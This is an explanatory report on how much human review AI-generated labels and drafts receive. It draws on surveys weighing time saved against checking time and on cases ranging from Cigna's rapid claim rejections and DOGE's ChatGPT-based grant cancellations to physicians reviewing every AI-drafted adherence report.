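A threshold that works on one set of cases can fail on another. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI diagnoses rather than documents. On one set of 551 cases, the half with the highest scores was accepted, and 98.9% of those diagnoses were correct. The half left for doctors to review contained 96.6% of all the errors. On sets with a wider range of illnesses or missing scans, the method couldn't reliably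 reach the 95% accuracy target, and every case had to go to a doctor.

### Medical articles and the choice of what to check

The US National Library of Medicine mainly uses importance to choose which articles people check. Since April 2022, software has assigned standard subject terms to articles from every journal in MEDLINE, the library's database of medical research. The library's *MTIX* (2024), which announced a new version of the software, said that people would also review roughly one-third of the articles. The reviewers concentrate on what matters most to users, such as clinical trials, systematic reviews and articles about genes or proteins.

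The National Library of Medicine tested the new software on about 40,000 articles against the terms that human indexers had chosen. Its overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 74%, up from 58% for the old version. For publication types, such as "clinical trial", it was 88%. So the library has people check labels on which the software does better than average, because a mistake there would spoil more searches. Using a confidence threshold would probably direct them to other labels. The two approaches can overlap, though, since the library also has people review cases it knows to be ambiguous. They review random sets of articles as well.

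Even with this checking, some errors reach users. *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* lists a 2025 study, *Filtering failure*, that examined how automated indexing affects searches for studies of humans, and another study that concluded the indexing "frequently overlooks important concepts". Indexing errors matter for the systematic reviews in the previous section because a study with the wrong subject terms may never appear in the search results, and then neither a person nor an AI can screen it.

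In the 2021 financial year, articles that people indexed by hand took 145 days on average, while automated indexing usually takes about a day. Most of the 145 days was presumably time in a queue, so the figures don't measure how many hours of work the library saves, or how many of those hours it now spends on checking.

The share of the library's articles that people check is unusually easy to measure, because each article's record has a tag, which anyone can search by, showing whether its indexing was automated or reviewed by a person. But the tag for reviewed indexing, "Curated", means only that a person looked at the terms, however briefly, and may have changed them.

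## What workers say in surveys about checking and time

Few offices tag each record to show whether a person reviewed it, so most figures on checking come from surveys. Nearly all of these surveys cover AI-written text or "AI output" in general, not sorting. Their results also seem to conflict. In October 2026 the technology site TechRadar published Cawley's *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work* and, ten days later, Cawley's *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem*, with a headline about how few workers verify what AI tells them. Survey figures can support either view, depending on who answers and what counts as checking.

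### How often people say they check

The largest survey to ask about checking is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. University researchers led the study, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*), including over 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

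About 56% of employees who use AI said they verify its output before using it "most of the time" or "always". But 66% said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it. The two figures are compatible because the 66% includes people who had done so only rarely, while 42% said they had done so at least sometimes.

When a survey asks whether people have ever skipped a check, those who say yes will mostly be people who use AI a lot. Someone who checks a random 95% of outputs has a 23% chance of having skipped at least one check after five outputs, and a 92% chance after 50.

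People with AI training were more likely to say they regularly engage critically with AI (53%, compared with 40% of those without training), but they were also more likely to report careless or inappropriate use (63% compared with 46%). That category includes uploading company data as well as skipping checks. The difference in careless or inappropriate use remained after the researchers adjusted for how often people used AI. Employees who trusted AI more tended to scrutinise it less, which fits the pattern among CoSLR's users, who expected to save more time if they trusted its unchecked output. The University of Melbourne and KPMG warn that people may play down behaviour that looks bad even in an anonymous survey, so the true rate of checking is probably below 56%.

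McKinsey's *The state of AI* comes closest to asking about the check share. In July 2024 the consulting firm surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries. Among those whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said employees reviewed everything it produced before use, and a similar share said they reviewed 20% or less. Respondents were estimating for their whole organisation, which few can have observed closely, and the content included images and chatbot replies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,719 people about their organisations' AI practices, including whether the organisations had decided when a person needs to validate AI output, though people may not follow such a rule.

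Two smaller surveys come from companies that sell document tools. *The AI Edit Effect* (Turquay, 2026) reports on a March 2026 survey of 1,000 US professionals by Smallpdf, which makes PDF software. It found that 29% of regular AI users don't fully review AI-written documents before sending them, and that 20% have sent one that later turned out to contain an error. In the *AI Oversight Gap Report* from Resume Now, which sells a CV builder, 35% of workers said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. Reading a document in full is a weaker test than verifying it, since a careful reader can still accept a plausible wrong figure without looking it up.

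### Hours saved and hours spent checking

The bleakest result comes from *Research Finds 89% of Executives Say AI Boosts Productivity* (2026), published by Foxit, another seller of PDF software. The polling company Sapio Research surveyed 1,000 office workers and 400 executives in the US and UK. Executives said AI saved them 4.6 hours a week and that they spent 4 hours 20 minutes checking its output, a net gain of 16 minutes. Workers said they saved 3.6 hours and spent 3 hours 50 minutes checking, a net loss of 14 minutes.

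Each net figure is a small difference between two guesses at much larger amounts of time. If workers underestimated their saving by just 7%, they had no net loss. Foxit's announcement doesn't give the wording of the questions, so it is unclear whether people had already subtracted their checking time when they said how much AI saved them. If they had, the workers' net saving was the full 3.6 hours. That would also explain why 79% of workers said they felt more productive.

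The widely quoted claim that rework uses up 37% of the time AI saves comes from *Beyond Productivity* by Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances. The polling firm Hanover Research surveyed 3,200 people for Workday in November 2025. All of them worked at companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue, and half were in leadership positions. Workday (2026) described rework in its press release as including "double-checking outputs", and Axios, in *Sure, AI is speeding up work — it's also creating more*, also said that rework included verification.

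But the method note at the end of the report defines lost time as time spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output "received from others". This excludes the time people spend checking their own AI's work. It is closer to a measure of the time lost when one person skips a check and a colleague has to fix the result. The 37% therefore compares the time people save with the time they lose to other people's AI use. Workday puts the loss for highly engaged employees at 1.5 weeks a year, or a little over an hour a week.

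Workday's report gives two versions of its figure on checking. On one page, 77% of a group of enthusiastic, heavily burdened users check AI output more rigorously than human work. On another, the 77% check it with "the same or more rigor", which could mean that many of them check both equally rigorously.

According to *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), from Glean, which sells a workplace AI platform, the company's Work AI Institute surveyed 6,000 full-time computer-based workers in the US, UK and Australia between December 2025 and January 2026. They reported saving about 11 hours a week with AI and spending 6.4 hours making it usable, which Glean calls "botsitting".

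Only about a third of the 6.4 hours is checking. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* lists 2.3 hours for giving the AI background information, 2.2 for supervising its output and 1.7 for debugging its mistakes. Supervision would use up 20% of the 11 hours, or 35% with debugging included. The largest item is supplying missing context, a problem Glean's product is meant to solve.

The 11 hours may also be a calculation rather than a figure workers gave. Workers said AI automates 27% of their output, and 27% of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours. If Glean calculated the saving this way, it is a gross figure, before subtracting time spent on the tools. The Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* reports that Paul Leonardi, a co-author of the study, said most people don't realise how long they spend working on the tools to get the savings they report.

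Other surveys give totals far below and far above these. Turquay gives an average of 33 minutes a week for correcting AI output, or about seven minutes for each of the 4.5 AI-assisted documents people produce. Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower, not faster* covers a survey of 1,000 UK decision-makers for UnlikelyAI, which sells AI it describes as fully accurate. Respondents estimated that their organisations' employees spend 2 hours 41 minutes a week using AI and 2 hours 30 minutes checking or redoing its work. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* covers a survey by Sage, which sells accounting software. In that survey, 48% of finance professionals said they spend at least 15 hours a week on verification, and 19% said more than 30.

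| Survey | Who answered | Saved per week | Spent per week | What the time spent covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxit | 1,000 office workers | 3.6 hours | 3.8 hours | Validating AI output |
| Foxit | 400 executives | 4.6 hours | 4.3 hours | Validating AI output |
| Workday | 3,200 leaders and employees | not given | 37% of time saved | Fixing AI output from other people |
| Glean | 6,000 computer-based workers | 11 hours | 6.4 hours | Giving context, supervising, debugging |
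| Onrec | 1,000 decision-makers, for their staff | not given | 2.5 hours | Checking or redoing |
| Turquay | US professionals who use AI | not given | 0.6 hours | Correcting |
| Accounting Today | Finance professionals | not given | 15 hours or more for 48% | Validation, audit trails, governance and more |

### Why the totals disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "saved". If a report used to take a worker 60 minutes, and with AI it takes 20 minutes to get a draft and 25 to check it, the worker could reasonably say that AI saves 40 minutes, leaving out the checking, or 15 minutes, counting it. A researcher who then subtracts the 25 minutes of checking gets a gain of 15 minutes from the first answer but a loss of 10 from the second, because the checking has been subtracted twice. The net-saving formula requires the first answer, and a survey has to word its question carefully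 to get it.

People proofread their own drafts and reviewed their colleagues' work before they had AI, so some of the checking isn't new. If a worker spends three hours a week checking AI drafts but used to spend one hour reviewing drafts, AI has added only two hours of checking.

Averages are also hard to interpret because a few people report very large savings. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 US adults in summer 2026. The university has no software to sell, and its sample is far larger than those in the company polls. The survey found that 55% of workers don't use AI regularly. Another 9% said they save a full workday or more each week, and they account for over half of the total time saved. Leaving them out would nearly halve the average saving per worker. Smallpdf removed outliers before it calculated its 33 minutes,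 so its figure may be low partly because it excluded people who spend hours on corrections. Workday had people choose a range of hours and counted each person at the middle of that range.

Results also depend on who is surveyed. The 9% in the Northeastern survey are a fifth of the workers who use AI at least monthly. In BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), 42% of regular AI users without management duties say they save at least a workday a week, as do 60% of leaders. BCG, a consulting firm, surveyed white-collar employees and may have used a stricter definition of regular use, so the two groups aren't the same. Still, the gap shows that readers can learn little about a typical worker from a single average.

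Independent surveys have mostly asked about time saved. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in mental effort. This could be because checking has replaced some of the writing, but other explanations also fit. The US Census Bureau has also collected data on how much faster workers complete tasks with AI, according to CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* (August 2026). Neither result includes the hours people spend checking.

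### Self-reported and measured time

Even a well-worded survey question depends on people knowing how they spend their time. Programmers in METR's early 2025 experiment overestimated, by about 40 percentage points on average, how much time AI saved them. METR timed whole tasks, so the measured times included any checking.

An error that large could mean that a reported gain was actually a loss. For example, a worker might believe AI saved 3.6 hours on tasks that would have taken 12 hours by hand, a saving of 30%. If the true effect is 40 percentage points worse, the tasks took 10% longer with AI, and the worker lost 1.2 hours. The experiment doesn't justify applying this correction to every survey, because it had only 16 participants, all programmers, and AI tools have improved a great deal since.

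METR's newer evidence comes from a survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR expected a gap like this, because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, even if it doesn't matter much to the project.

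The same problem can affect claims about sorting. If a ministry used to read a sample of 1,000 letters and now has an AI label all 10,000, a comparison with the 167 hours needed to label them all by hand overstates the time saved, because nobody would have labelled them all.

METR had several reasons to doubt the answers to its survey. Its own staff, who know about the earlier experiment, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR says surveys have generally shown larger gains than experiments, but it can't say how much of the difference is exaggeration, since most of the experiments used older AI.

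People may also misjudge their checking time, and it's hard to guess whether they overestimate or underestimate it. Someone who glances at 50 outputs a day will probably forget most of the glances. But 51% of the UK decision-makers in Onrec's account find validating AI output frustrating, and an annoying task can seem longer than it is. The logs from Consult avoid this problem because they don't rely on memory.

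### Whether people check important work more

The surveys give only indirect evidence on whether people check more when the work is more important, because they compare industries or job types. McKinsey found that people in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than others to say their organisations review all AI output. This may be because mistakes in that work can be expensive, or because these firms routinely reviewed junior staff's drafts long before AI.

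Turquay reports no sign that finance workers check more than other people. One in three said they don't read AI-written documents word for word before sending them, compared with 29% of all regular users. Only about 110 people in the survey worked in finance, so the four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

In Workday's survey, human resources staff made up 38% of the employees who do the most rework. Workday attributes this to the sensitivity of decisions about people, for which an adequate document is rarely good enough. But Workday's measure of rework covers fixing other people's AI output, so human resources staff may instead be receiving worse drafts.

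Finance leaders say they want to be able to check. In the Sage survey, 71% said they would veto an AI tool that was 99% accurate if it couldn't give a readable explanation for each decision. But that answer is about what they would buy, and they could insist on explanations without reading them. A better survey would ask the same people how they handled their last important document and their last routine one. The closest result so far is from the chatbot survey described earlier, in which 38.9% of people said high-stakes subjects prompt them to double-check.

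What employers measure may also matter. Glean found that at organisations that track only productivity, 74% of workers admitted to at least one careless practice, such as delivering AI work they couldn't explain. The share was 64% at organisations that also track quality. The practices include using unapproved tools, so only part of the difference can be about checking. Still, the theory of private costs predicts a difference in this direction, because tracking quality makes workers bear more of the consequences of an error.

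### Checking a label and checking a draft

A label takes much less time to check than a draft. Consult's reviewers needed about 20 seconds for each answer, while the experts in OpenAI's GDPval study needed 109 minutes to review a piece of office work. For a label, the checker verifies one claim about one document, usually with the evidence on the same screen, whereas a draft can contain dozens of claims and the checker also has to notice what is missing. Correcting a label takes a few clicks, but a draft may need rewriting.

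Checking a label can take a larger share of the original working time than reviewing a draft, though. Most of the work of labelling a letter is reading it, and the checker has to read it again. Writing is much slower than reading, so someone reviewing a draft skips the slowest part. In GDPval, reviewing drafts took 27% as long as doing the task, while in the experiments with government records and court files, checking labels took 58% to 74% as long as working unaided.

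The comparison makes drafts look better than they are, because many need substantial repairs after the review. It is also valid only if reviewers can judge a draft without returning to its sources. Properly checking a summary of 50 letters would mean reading all 50, which would take nearly as long as writing the summary by hand.

When the labels only feed into a chart of themes, checking a sample of the sorted documents can be enough. The survey totals can't capture this advantage of sorting. A worker who sends ten reports to ten clients needs to check all ten, because each client relies on a single report.

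The other tasks counted in the survey totals also work differently in sorting. Glean's respondents spend 2.3 hours a week giving AI the background it needs for one task after another. An official who sorts letters writes the instructions and approves the themes once for the whole batch. Foxit's finding that checking cancels out the saving therefore doesn't apply to sorting. At the checking speeds measured in the experiments, and not counting set-up and corrections, an office that checks every label still saves some time, and one that checks a tenth of them saves about 93%.

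## Reported cases of very light and very heavy checking

Surveys record what people say about their checking, but a leaked file or a lawsuit occasionally shows what they did, including how long they looked at the items. It also shows how many items the software sorted and what checking the organisation had promised.

### Insurance claims at 1.2 seconds each

In many US states, one of a health insurer's doctors must review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. Over two months in 2022, doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, signed more than 300,000 rejections and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported these figures from internal records in 2023.

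Cigna's software was rule-based and more than ten years old, so it wasn't AI sorting in the modern sense. It flagged claims that didn't match a list called PXDX, which shows the illnesses for which Cigna will pay for each test or procedure. Doctors then approved the rejections in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that approving 50 took ten seconds. According to former employees, the doctors saw no patient records, so spending longer on each batch would have told them little.

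Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. It would take nearly 1,700 hours at about 20 seconds each, the typical time for checking one consultation answer in Consult. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the two months, which is about 40 hours of work at the 1.2-second average.

Cigna had a financial reason to skip the review. Former executives said that an ordinary rejection, in which a nurse and then a doctor review the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would lead to 17,800 more rejections a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per rejection, less than an ordinary review would have cost.

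Nobody has published an error rate for PXDX. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, and PBS News Hour reports that customers of US insurers appealed about 0.2% of 49 million denials in 2021.

Appeals against another kind of Cigna decision suggest that mistakes can be common. ProPublica later reported that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. At least 16% of all such refusals were therefore overturned. But PXDX handles claims after treatment, and some appeals may have succeeded because patients sent in new evidence.

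Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care. In 2023 a House of Representatives committee asked Cigna for documents about PXDX, which several state and federal regulators were already looking into. According to The Hospitalist, two members of Cigna's health plans also sued in California, alleging that the company had broken a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review.

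### Humanities grants and a borrowed signature

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), by the federal judge who heard the grant holders' case, describes how the government chose the grants.

Two young staffers, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, ran the selection. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting unit, and had no experience awarding grants. The agency's own staff had already rated its grants for any link to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. To find more grants to cancel, Fox gave ChatGPT about 1,160 short project descriptions and asked whether each one related "at all" to DEI. He didn't define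 DEI, and he limited each answer to 120 characters.

ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and for a plan to digitise old books with movable flaps, on the grounds that it would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts". Fox copied ChatGPT's reasons word for word into the spreadsheets used to choose which grants to cancel.

Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox read the descriptions but none of the applications. They had only the same few lines as ChatGPT, so they couldn't have noticed when a description was misleading. The plastics label was a simpler mistake, which anyone comparing it with the description could have caught.

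About three weeks passed between the staffers' first meeting with the agency's leaders and the cancellations. Two people working full time could have spent nearly ten minutes on each grant in that period, although Fox and Cavanaugh also had other agencies to deal with. No log records how long they spent.

Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, objected to some of the results. Nobody had told him about ChatGPT, but he could see the reasons in the spreadsheet. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that funding should continue where those reasons showed no link to DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation. DOGE staff then typed McDonald's name at the bottom of the cancellation letters, which McMahon calls "a fig leaf".

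The letters carried a responsible person's name in both cases, even though Cigna's doctors hadn't looked at the file. They had the power to stop a rejection, which McDonald, who did look, lacked.

Better checking of the labels might not have saved many grants. McDonald's email implies that the list included projects that even the spreadsheet showed as having no DEI link, and another senior official testified that the staffers also wanted to cut whatever didn't fit the new administration's priorities. The staffers listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40.

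The government argued that the review lawfully carried out the president's orders and that McDonald had made the final decision, as McDonald testified. McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She also refused to let the government blame ChatGPT, because labels that officials adopt become the government's own. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) quotes Cavanaugh's deposition, in which he said in his defence that he didn't regret that people had lost income, because cutting the federal deficit was more important.

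### Veterans' contracts and an unknown amount of checking

In a third case, also involving DOGE and often cited as another example of careless automation, the sorting was certainly careless, but there is much less evidence about the checking.

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, wrote an AI tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. He had a first version by his second day on the job. The tool labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", according to ProPublica, which obtained the code and the list. The department says it has 76,000 contracts.

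The AI model read only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. It valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. ProPublica also found that it had flagged internet services for the department's offices and maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely. The model had failed to extract any details of the ceiling-lift contract, and it recommended cancellation partly for lack of evidence that the work was medical.

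Lavingia said that he gave the list to the department's employees, that they corrected the wrong values, and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The department said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. It had made similar promises in March, when it announced the end of 585 contracts after what it called a "deliberative, multi-level review" (Washington Technology, *Democrats raise alarm over AI-driven contract cuts at VA*, 2025). In a press release of 3 March, quoted by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, it said that career experts could stop any cancellation they thought would harm veterans. Lavingia didn't start until 17 March, so that assurance can't be about his list.

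The best evidence of hurried checking also concerns the period before Lavingia's tool. Employees told ProPublica that they sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited each defence to 255 characters.

The number of cancellations roughly limits how many of the AI's suggestions the department could have followed. By June 2025, Democratic senators had counted 655 cancelled contracts, ProPublica reported. Even if all of them had been on Lavingia's list, about two-thirds of the flagged contracts would still have been in place. ProPublica could match only about two dozen cancellations to the list, including a contract to maintain a gene sequencer for cancer research. Staff may have rejected most of the AI's suggestions or not yet reached them. Many employees said they couldn't see who made the final decisions.

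### Doctors who checked everything

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite extreme in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*. They built a system that drafts reports for patients with long-term illnesses on how well they are keeping to their treatment, and sorts the patients into "urgent", "attention" and "stable". Most of the evidence concerns the AI-written drafts, so it is only indirectly about sorting.

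Three physicians reviewed 24 cases, eight each. The system put each passage of its draft beside a chart of the patient's data so they could check it quickly, and it sent nothing to a patient without a physician's approval. After each case, the physicians rated the draft from 1 to 10 on several measures, with 5 meaning as good as their usual practice. The ratings averaged 4.86. The physicians changed about 8% of the text and found one minor safety concern and no serious ones.

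The physicians didn't feel they had saved time. Their average rating for time and effort was 4.79 (95% confidence interval about 4.4 to 5.1), which is consistent with at most a very small improvement over writing the reports by hand. One physician consistently rated the system worse than usual practice. Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox": the physicians remained responsible for every word, so they checked it all, however good the drafts were.

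That explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. All three physicians had the same responsibility, so there was nobody to compare them with. Nobody timed the work either. Writing a report by hand takes at least 15 minutes, but a rating of 4.79 can't be converted into minutes. The physicians were also new to the system, and 14 of the 24 cases were urgent, so they may have been more careful than they would be in an ordinary week.

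The urgency labels seem to have been more useful. They received an average rating of 5.04, about the same as the physicians' own practice, and Zhang and colleagues report that they helped bring high-priority patients to the physicians' attention. Physicians can use the labels to decide whom to deal with first and still read every report, so the labels can help patients who need a quick response even if they save the physicians no time. Nobody measured how much sooner the urgent patients got attention.

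### Who pays for a mistake

The people in these cases faced very different consequences for getting something wrong.

| Case | Who could check | Who suffers from a wrong label or draft | Pressure on the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Company doctors | Patients, who get the bill | Monthly scorecards of cases cleared |
| Humanities grants | Two DOGE staffers | Grant holders | DOGE's push for quick cancellations |
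| Veterans' contracts | Department staff | Veterans and contractors | A 30-day deadline for the whole review |
| Adherence reports | Three physicians | Patients, and physicians through liability | Responsibility for the whole report |

They fit the theory of private costs, in which people check less when someone else bears the loss. The monthly scorecards showed Cigna's doctors how fast they were clearing PXDX cases. Slow work would stand out there, but doctors would usually hear nothing more about claims they had wrongly rejected. ProPublica doesn't report whether the scores affected anyone's pay.

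Appeals were too rare to change this. Suppose each rejection saves the insurer $135, 5% of patients appeal, and each appeal costs $300 to handle. Even if every rejection were wrong and every appeal succeeded, appeals would cost the insurer an average of only $22 per rejection, and it would keep the other $113. Under these assumptions, an insurer that cared only about its own costs would never spend $300 to check a claim before rejecting it.

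The physicians were in nearly the opposite position. Zhang and colleagues note that doctors remain fully liable when they use AI, and that malpractice insurance often covers human errors but excludes incidents involving AI. A physician who skipped a check to save a few minutes would risk a loss that insurance might not cover. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting physicians check selectively, based on the AI's confidence, but say legal and insurance rules would have to change too.

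Incentives also affect which mistakes people look for. Lavingia's instructions to the AI included corrections based on its earlier mistakes, so somebody had been reading its output. But all the corrections ProPublica found were for contracts the AI had failed to flag. Lavingia thought one set probably came from a colleague who said the tool wasn't aggressive enough. The adherence system errs on the side of caution instead, marking a case as urgent whenever a patient misses an essential measurement, such as a daily blood pressure reading, whatever the other data show. This may give a physician some unnecessary reading, but it makes the system less likely to miss a patient in danger.

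### Why the failures are easier to find

These cases don't show how common either extreme is. Nobody has a reason to leak a spreadsheet or go to court when an office checks a sensible share of its documents and catches most of the mistakes. Offices that check too much rarely make the news either, because the waste falls mainly on their own staff. The adherence study exists because the people who built the system also evaluated it and published a disappointing result.

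Very light checking can stay hidden too. The government first gave the court 27 documents about the humanities grants, and none of them mentioned ChatGPT. Its role emerged only after McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. Most people who receive a wrong decision can't force an organisation to hand over its files. Insurance executives told ProPublica that systems like Cigna's existed in various forms across the industry, but there are no comparable figures for other insurers.

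Audits could give more representative evidence, because an auditor can examine offices where nothing has gone visibly wrong. The inspector general for Veterans Affairs reviewed the AI chat tools that the department gives to clinical staff and found, according to FedScoop, that poor governance had limited the department's ability to monitor errors. Those tools produce text and don't sort documents, so the finding doesn't show how carefully staff checked Lavingia's list.
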